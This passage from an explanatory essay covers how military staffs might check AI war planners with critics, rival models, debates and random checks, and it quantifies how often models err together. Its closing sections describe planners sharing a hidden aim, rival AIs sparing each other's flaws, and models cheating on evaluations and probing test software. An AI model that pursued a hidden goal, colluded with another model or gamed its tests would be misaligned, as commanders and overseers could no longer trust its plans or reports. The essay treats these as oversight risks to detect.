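|---|---|---|---|
| The only critic flags it | 1.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Either of two critics flags it | 1.9 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Both critics flag it | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

If the team has a day, it should check everything that either critic flags, but if it has only an hour, it should start with the points that both flag. A team with only one critic and two hours can check four objections. If it picks them at random, it will confirm fewer than one real flaw on average. It would do better to start with objections that would change the commander's decision and that someone can settle with a radio call. A false alarm that nobody has time to check can also do harm if the planners delay another day to fix a flaw that doesn't exist.

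Real critics may do better than the invented one. For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10 percent of the flags raised on unaltered papers were clearly false. To match that on the invented plan, a critic could flag only about one sound point in 200. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Zubeldia and colleagues counted false flags as a share of all flags. Even published papers have plenty of small faults, and correct flags on those faults keep that share low. They also left out vague complaints and didn't count doubtful ones as false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30 percent false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. A staff should therefore redo the calculations before acting on a critic's complaint about fuel or timing.

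A large number of comments can be a burden even if most are right. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false. At five minutes a comment, a red team would need more than four hours to consider 51 comments.

### Generating enemy responses and simulating the results

AI can also help a red cell by suggesting more ways for the enemy to respond. Vidra and colleagues tested a simple, game-theoretic version of this in their 50 invented scenarios, which ranged from stopping ships at sea to evacuating civilians. Their program generates several enemy plans, scores each one and keeps the best. The score of a plan is

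0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

and the friendly side's advantage is

(friendly score − enemy score + 2) / 4

so 0.5 means that the two plans are equally good. The average advantage fell from 0.516 against a single enemy plan to 0.498 against the better of two, 0.485 against the best of eight and 0.479 against the best of sixteen. Because it was still falling at sixteen, none of these figures shows how the friendly plans would do against the best enemy plan the program could generate.

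A larger weakness is that the formula scores the two plans separately. The formula therefore ranks the same enemy plan as the best reply to every friendly plan, and gives the enemy no credit for exploiting a particular plan's weak point. At the river, the main worry is a reply that exploits the nine-day wait, such as scattering the reserve into the woods and mining the far bank.

Vidra and colleagues also tried a version with a built-in red team. Five software agents, with roles such as intelligence and supply, each proposed a plan for the friendly side. Other agents attacked the proposals, and the program repaired the two best. It chose a repaired plan in 76 percent of scenarios, but the chosen plans faced only slightly less enemy pressure than the others on the shortlist. The study didn't test a language model in any of these roles.

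A mistake they found in their own software is a warning for anyone who runs many simulations. One setting was supposed to change how a scenario was framed, but varying it didn't change the results at all, because the program stored the setting and never used it. A red team that changes the reserve's speed and still gets a nine-day wait might conclude that the speed doesn't matter, when the simulator may not be using the new figure. The team should try an absurd value, such as a reserve that can't move at all, and check that the simulated battles change. It should do this before running thousands of battles with different speeds, water levels and arrival times for the bridging column to find the conditions in which crossing now beats waiting.

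Much of the military interest in AI-generated enemies is still at the proposal stage. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, argue that officers learn to beat a scripted exercise rather than a thinking opponent. They propose using AI to generate enemies that adapt, with instructors still in charge and regular evaluation to check that the training works. They expect this to make officers more adaptable, creative and confident, but have not measured these effects. Greater confidence would also have a downside, since red teams are often meant to reduce it.

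*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists simulating enemy reactions and predicting outcomes among possible uses. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot generated the list, and the paper cites warnings that language models may escalate conflicts disproportionately. A test against people may provide better evidence. In *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, Harper (2026) reported in October on planned games in which Marines and other American service members would face an AI-controlled enemy, with drone swarms and carrier groups. The results could show whether an AI enemy can surprise experienced players, but not whether it can find the flaws in a written plan.

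### Questioning the planner

A red team can ask an AI planner as many questions as it likes, but a fluent answer may not give the real reason for the plan. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person can rely on such questioning without seeing how the AI reached its answer. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who chooses what to check.

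The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. Before the questioning starts, the organizer lists every requirement, for instance that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. The organizer then draws one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule, and the organizer accepts it only after enough checks have passed. If the list has J requirements and the organizer carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least c, a schedule with a conflict passes each check with a probability of at most

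1 − c / J

whatever the AI says. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, this is 0.991. The organizer needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent.

That is so many checks that, for a list this short, it would be better to check everything. Going through all 100 requirements twice takes 200 checks and, if there were only one conflict, would miss it just 1 percent of the time with the same reliability. Longer reviews are also more likely to reject a sound schedule, because one mistake by the organizer can cause a rejection. Even if the AI always answers well, the chance of accepting a sound schedule after ten checks is only guaranteed to be at least about 35 percent.

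A war plan as a whole doesn't meet the method's conditions, but parts of it might.

| Condition | At the river |
|---|---|
| The claim is definitely true or false | Met by "no two units use the bridge at once", but not by "waiting is worth the cost" |
| A false claim has a known chance of failing each check | Met if the staff can list every requirement, as for a bridge timetable, but not for everything the enemy might do |
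| Fixed records settle each check | Usually met for the division's own units, but seldom for the enemy's |
| The checker has a known, low error rate | Unknown for tired officers until someone measures it |
| An honest planner can supply the evidence | Not met if the planner can't put its reasons into words |

As in a debate, the staff has to test a claim it can check, such as "every strike hits a unit that could otherwise reach the river in time", instead of asking what the planner's purpose is. Suppose the plan has 40 strikes, and ten of them hit units too far back to matter. Each random check has a one in four chance of picking one of the ten, so eleven checks, if done correctly, would show that the claim is false about 96 percent of the time. Random checks are much more likely to catch a purpose that affects many parts of a plan than a single false entry. The staff would need its own information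 about where the enemy units are and how fast they can move, and a strike that fails the check could still be an honest mistake.

An AI model could do the questioning, but conversation can't replace random checks. In simulations described in the same paper, one model defended its answers and another questioned it freely. On graduate-level science questions, a weaker model accepted deliberately wrong answers in 6 to 9 percent of runs. On a harder set of exam questions, it accepted unchanged 32 percent of its partner's wrong answers and only 25 percent of the right ones, so an observer couldn't use its acceptance to judge which answers were right. No people took part, so the figures don't show how well officers would do.

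The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the planner changes its plan after a failed check, the staff has to start again.

### Whether people or the AI should go first

People find it hard to judge independently after seeing an AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One kind of help that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, where people's own judgment mattered most, the gain was 5 points and could easily have been chance.

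*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) likewise found that people relied too much on an AI after seeing its full output. A debate contrasting two outputs seemed to prevent this, but it also didn't help people when the AI was right, so they may have ignored it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies a related obstacle for people checking an AI they know is usually right. A staff is in that position with any planner that has done well in exercises.

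A red team also risks examining only the issues that the AI raises. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) uses a small feasibility study to suggest that a detailed AI critique covers many issues but influences which ones people notice. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with AI help started from the AI's comments, and they kept or deleted these more often than they added their own. Their editing removed false alarms, but they were likely to miss a flaw that the AI had missed.

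Red teams would probably do better if each officer wrote down objections before seeing the AI's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites research in which "cognitive forcing", making people think for themselves before accepting an AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. That research was about accepting answers, but the same habit should also help officers find flaws in a plan. Twenty minutes of silent writing would be enough to start. In an emergency, two officers could write their own lists while the rest of the team begins checking the AI's.

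Working in this order also lets the team count, over several exercises, the confirmed flaws that only the officers found and those that only the AI found. If the officers' lists never include a confirmed flaw that the AI missed, the team can stop writing them.

Officers may still drop a good objection because the AI didn't raise it. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the plan is wrong about the enemy's mines, and the critic from the false-alarm example examines that point without flagging it. The officer's estimate should fall to 19 percent, which is still high enough to justify a check if the mines could stop the crossing. If the officer's objection is that the plan leaves something out, the AI's failure to flag it should count for much less, because Litvak's systems missed omissions.

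## When rival planners make the same error or share the same aim

Suppose the staff at the river brings in a rival planner, and it also recommends waiting nine days. This agreement shouldn't reassure the staff if both planners took the reserve's speed from a map that shows the flooded road as open, because the rival has then repeated the first planner's mistake. Such a mistake is a correlated error if the two systems make it together more often than they would by chance.

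### What agreement is worth

Suppose each planner misses a certain kind of flaw with probability p. If the planners err independently, the chance that both miss it is p × p. Otherwise the correlation, r, measures how far the true figure is above p², as a share of the largest possible excess:

r = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p × (1 − p)]

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each planner has a probability p = 0.1 of missing a flaw, and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, both planners miss the flaw 1 percent of the time. If r is 0.5, both miss it 5.5 percent of the time (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). If r is 1, both miss it 10 percent of the time, so adding a rival doesn't improve the chance of catching it.

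Suppose the only options are waiting and crossing now, the staff initially considers them equally likely to be right, and each planner is right 90 percent of the time. Once the first planner recommends waiting, the odds that waiting is right are 9 to 1. If the rival agrees and the errors are independent, Bayes' rule raises the odds to 0.81 to 0.01, or 81 to 1. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.5, the chance that both are right is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.055, so the odds are only about 15.5 to 1. If the planners disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and because they are equally accurate, the odds fall to 1 to 1 whatever the correlation.

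If the planners are independent, agreement multiplies the odds by 9 and disagreement divides them by 9. With a correlation of 0.5, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.7, but disagreement still divides them by 9.

| Correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | First planner wrong, if they agree | First planner wrong, if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 3.8% | 50% |
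| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | – |

Correlation also makes disagreements rarer. An independent rival would disagree with 90 percent of the first planner's wrong answers, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would disagree with only 45 percent. A staff should therefore look into every disagreement. Until the staff knows how correlated the planners are, it should treat their agreement as worth only slightly more than one planner's opinion. Real plans involve more than two options, which helps a little, because two wrong planners may recommend different things and so reveal that there is a problem.

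### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Software engineers have studied the problem of shared errors in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program without talking to each other and the versions vote on each answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

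The teams didn't have to copy each other for this to happen. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain it with a model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which some inputs are harder than others for everybody. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, then the chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is

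(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally hard, so some correlation between planners' errors is almost unavoidable. Suppose two planners share no data, developer or method, and their errors on any particular river crossing are independent. Nine in ten crossings are easy, and each planner gets 5 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones wrong. Each planner's overall error rate is then 10 percent. The chance that both are wrong is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

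Redundancy still helped in the 1986 experiment. When three versions voted, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But as Littlewood and colleagues warn, some trios did considerably worse than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular trio.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models, which used five coding tools to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of screening test as in 1986 and were then run on a million random cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 such cases, compared with about 3 expected.

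Varying the tool and the language did not prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Other failures came from the specification, which was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results under the specification's rule for comparing numbers.

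Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and had each trio vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and 68 percent of trios had no failures, compared with 56 percent of single programs. Much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for single programs would have been about 173. A trio can't outvote a mistake that two of its members share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. Adding planners would likewise protect a commander better against one unusually bad planner than against a mistake that most planners make.

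### How often AI models are wrong together

The missile program is a single problem, but larger studies have also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two wrong models gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. When two models chose different wrong answers, someone comparing them would at least have seen a disagreement.

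The correlation was higher for models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. In its simplest form it is

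(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree. A commander will want the strongest rival available, and on this evidence the strongest rival may also be the one most likely to share the first planner's mistakes.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests, while weaker ones tended to fail alike. This differs from what Kim and Goel found, possibly because the tasks were different. A multiple-choice question can have one wrong answer that attracts even good models, whereas a program can go wrong in many ways. Military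 plans can also go wrong in many ways, so Kim and Goel's trend may not apply to them.

But even in this study the failures were far from independent. Voting among three programs improved reliability only 43 percent as much as it would have if the failures had been independent, and only 27 percent as much when all three programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. The failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a problem for war planning, because commanders most need a second opinion in unusual situations.

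Adding more planners may help less than the figures for pairs suggest. Suppose three planners each fail 10 of 100 exercises, and each pair fails 4 together. These figures don't show whether every pair fails the same 4 exercises. If so, the commander has no good plan to choose from in those 4. If each pair instead fails a separate 4, the commander has at least one good plan in every exercise.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same mathematics problem. They did so on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but even 3 percent is above the prediction. No rule for choosing among the models' answers can succeed on those 17 problems, because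 all the answers are wrong.

Chen also gave models the same science questions in two formats. When the questions were multiple-choice, there were essentially none that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 of 79 questions. Planning a river crossing is an open-ended task, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of planners look safer than it is.

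A commander might hope to predict which planners will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this by compressing the text that 38 models wrote. If C is the size of a compressed file, the distance between texts x and y is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two answers that compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. If they shared more patterns, the joint file and the distance would both be smaller. Tieman and Markou removed the part of the distance that comes from which characters the models use, then compared the rest with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. On all ten, models whose writing was less alike tended to share fewer errors, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for ability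 and similarity of meaning.

That is a weak relationship. The most different pairs still shared more errors than chance would produce, scoring 0.086 on a scale where 0 is chance, about half the 0.167 scored by the most similar pairs. A staff could use such a test to narrow a list of possible rivals, but would still need to measure how often the chosen one shares the first planner's errors.

### Where shared errors come from

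*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share when one checks the other's work. The article is about software security, but all six have counterparts in the river case.

| What the planners share | A possible shared error at the river |
|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned from histories in which hasty crossings usually failed |
| A parent model | Both inherited the same poor estimate of how fast armor moves |
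| Training method and developer | Both received rewards for destroying enemy units |
| Tools and information | Both use a map that shows the flooded road as open |
| Method of checking | Both judge plans by learned patterns, and neither adds up marching times |
| Statement of the task | Both take "least loss" to mean losses on the day of the crossing |

Buying the rival planner from another company removes only some of the causes of shared errors. Companies train on much of the same public text, and one company may have trained its model on answers from another's. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

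A fair debate makes the problem worse in one respect, because it requires both planners to have the same intelligence, simulator and written aim, and an error in any of these will mislead both. The staff could have the planners draw up their first plans from different sources, such as separate estimates of the reserve's speed, and then share all their sources before the debate. If a disagreement disappears after they share them, the staff would know which estimate to check.

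The written aim is harder to vary. If it doesn't say whether "least loss" covers the next week of fighting, two planners can make the same wrong guess, and a third would probably make it too. An officer who heard the commander give the order could notice this by reading one paragraph.

Keeping teams apart can even create shared errors. Airbus used separately written software for flight control on the A320. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important defense against errors in the requirements. Similarly, an army that forbids the developers of two rival planners to talk to each other may stop them from discovering that they have both misunderstood what the commander wants.

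### Making the planners differ

The simplest remedy is to use planners from different developers, though the measured effect is modest. In Kim and colleagues' data, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, with other features held equal. An army would have to pay for another contract, approve another system for secret networks and train officers to use it. This may still be worthwhile, because a separate developer is also less likely to have used the same rewards.

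A more unusual rival may be a less accurate one. If the planners' error rates, p₁ and p₂, differ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁ × p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the first planner errs in 10 percent of cases. If a rival errs equally often and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first planner's, both will be wrong in 5.5 percent of cases. If the rival errs twice as often but the correlation is only 0.1, both will be wrong in 3.2 percent. The weaker rival is therefore the better check, but the planners will disagree in 24 percent of cases instead of 9, and in most of these the rival will be wrong. Whether the weaker rival is worth using depends on how many disagreements the staff has time to investigate.

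This holds only if the staff investigates disagreements instead of counting votes. When Chen combined three models of unequal quality by majority vote, the trios were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than their best member on a hard set of questions, because the weaker models outvoted the strongest one. When the models were of similar quality, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

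A bigger change is to use a rival that doesn't rely on a language model. A search-based planner has an explicit model of roads, units and marching times, tries out many sequences of moves, and keeps the one with the best score. Its mistakes come mainly from that model and the scoring rule, both of which people can read. Changing only a language model's architecture may do much less, since early analysis by Goel and colleagues suggested that this may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

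In theory, using different methods can do better than independence. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of the difficulty model in which each method has its own hard cases. Suppose the language-model planner finds one crossing in ten hard, the search-based planner finds a different one in ten hard, and the error rates are again 55 percent on hard crossings and 5 percent on the rest. The chance that both are wrong is then

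(0.1 × 0.55 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.55) + (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0075

or 0.75 percent, which is less than the 1 percent that independence would give. Nobody knows whether the hard cases of real planners differ this neatly. Crossings with little intelligence about the enemy are probably hard for both.

The drawback is that people have to build the explicit model by entering the roads, the units and the rules of combat, and the planner can't consider a ruse that the model leaves out. If the planner takes its marching times from the first planner's simulator, it will repeat the first planner's mistake about the road. It could also copy a wrong aim if its designers reuse the score that trained the first planner, so the staff should have someone write a new score from the commander's stated aim.

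Simple calculations can catch some flaws and require fewer resources. A program that adds up road lengths, speeds and fuel can't judge whether waiting is wise, but it doesn't share a language model's tendencies. Ghanem argues that such fixed checks restore independence for the types of fault they cover. At the river, the program could check whether the division can cross in 36 hours, but not whether the enemy commander will commit the reserve.

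Human critics bring experience that didn't come from the planner's training, and they can question the aim itself. But they are slow, and the students in the 1986 experiment also made the same mistakes as one another. Officers may have learned the same doctrine the planner trained on, and they may feel the usual pressure in a staff to agree. Ghanem adds that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it, which is another reason for officers to write down their objections first.

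A rival planner can still be valuable. In a 1985 experiment cited by Littlewood and colleagues, professional programmers worked to commercial standards, and a second version of a program masked about 70 percent of the failures that the first would have had alone. Adding the second version less than doubled the cost, because the backup could be less complete than the main version. An army might build a rival that checks only river crossings, or only supply, for less than the price of a second full planner.

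### Measuring the correlation

An army can also measure the correlation directly, using exercises in which the staff knows the right answer or at least where a plan is flawed. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the original system's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else has planted. If the rival misses 55 percent of the first planner's flaws but 10 percent of those planted by officers, the ratio is 5.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the rival is equally likely to miss either kind.

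The planted flaws have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. If officers plant obvious mistakes, such as a tank unit crossing a footbridge, the rival will catch nearly all of them, and the ratio will be high even if the planners' errors are independent. Officers who haven't seen the planner's work could instead take flaws from old staff plans.

Suppose the staff runs 200 exercises, the first planner is wrong in 20, and the rival makes the same mistake in 11 of those. The rival's error rate on these cases is 55 percent, but with only 20 cases the true rate could be from about 32 to 77 percent. If the rival's overall error rate is 10 percent, the correlation between the two planners' errors is between roughly 0.24 and 0.74. The staff could reject the hypothesis that the planners err independently, but could not tell a commander precisely how much weight to give their agreement.

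Very low rates of shared failure are even harder to establish. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers must see about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand uses. The tests must also resemble real use, and an army's exercises may leave out the edge cases in which Nogueira and colleagues found the most overlap. The staff would have to measure again after a major update to either planner.

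With three or more planners, the staff should also count the exercises in which all of them are wrong, because that number can't be calculated from the figures for pairs.

If the staff uses an AI model to judge the planners' debate, the judge's errors also matter. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time, but judged a more accurate Llama model to be right only 67 percent of the time. The staff should therefore include the judge in the same measurements as the planners.

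### When the planners share an aim

So far both planners have shared the commander's aim but had the facts wrong. Two planners might instead share a hidden aim. If training rewarded both for enemy losses, they may both recommend the nine days of strikes even though they have correctly concluded that the road is under water.

A shared error and a shared aim look alike at first, because in either case the rival doesn't object. The staff can try to tell them apart as it would with a single planner, by correcting the facts and seeing whether the planners still propose nine days of strikes. Planners with a shared aim may also disagree in ways that don't help the commander. If the rival proposes eight days instead of nine, the staff may spend the whole debate on the ninth day and never ask about the other eight.

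Correlation matters even more for rare problems like this one. The staff at the river thought there was a 1 percent chance that the first planner had this hidden purpose. If the rival has the same chance and the two are independent, the chance that both have it is 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1 in 200, fifty times as high. A common training reward could easily produce such a correlation, because both planners would probably learn the same things from it.

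There is some evidence that unwanted conduct is widespread. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the models searched the internet for solutions and probed the software that was testing them, among other things, and fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that training and alignment techniques were responsible. If so, developers that use similar techniques may independently produce models with similar conduct.

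Planners may still differ in how often they cheat. Suppose an army tests two planners, and one cheats in 8 percent of runs and the other in 60 percent. The gap would show that heavy cheating isn't inevitable, and the army would have good reason to prefer planners that cheat less.

However, the gap wouldn't show that the two planners cheat independently, because the rates measure only how often each one cheats, not on which tasks. If they cheated independently, both would cheat on about 5 percent of tasks (0.08 × 0.6). But the rates would be the same if they never cheated on the same task, or if the more honest planner cheated only where the other did too. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the planners run by run on the same tasks.

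Even if two planners cheat independently, they could still share an aim. One might break rules to destroy more of the enemy, while the other pursues the same aim within the rules. The nine days of strikes break no rule, so a test for cheating might not catch the planner that recommended them. A better test for a shared aim would give both planners the river scenario with the reserve two weeks' march away and check whether both still recommend the strikes.

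### Planners that spare each other

Two planners could also benefit from not exposing each other. Similarly, two contractors who inspect each other's bridges year after year may each overlook a few cracks, expecting the other to do the same.

A zero-sum reward is meant to stop the planners from going easy on each other, because one planner's loss in a debate is the other's gain. But the reward covers only the debate. If training has also taught the planners to pursue a goal outside it, such as getting commanders to adopt their plans, each may do better over many plans if neither attacks too hard. If both favor enemy losses, a rival that attacked the proposed strikes to win the debate would work against its own goal by making the staff less likely to approve them.

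Two planners with the same training may both hold back criticism of a plan without communicating, because each has learned to respond to the situation in the same way. Goel and colleagues mention in passing that similarity between AI agents could improve cooperation but also help them to scheme together. They didn't test this, and the evidence on shared errors doesn't show that AI planners would hold back criticism of each other's plans.

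A staff can discourage a rival from sparing the first planner by rewarding it only for flaws that officers confirm, and by changing rivals so that no two planners face each other indefinitely. It can also check whether the rival treats the first planner's work differently. If the rival catches most of the flaws that officers plant in their own plans but misses similar flaws in the first planner's plans, the staff could show it plans without saying who wrote them, rewritten in a standard format that gives only orders, times and places. If the rival then catches more of the flaws in the first planner's plans, it was probably favoring that planner. If it misses as many as before, a shared blind spot or a shared aim is more likely.

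This test could fail if the rival still recognizes the planner's work. Ghanem cites research in which AI evaluators recognized and favored their own writing, and a distinctive way of timing strikes might be recognizable in any format. A rival that repeatedly misses the first planner's flaws is a poor check on it, and the commander can replace the rival without first finding out why it misses them.
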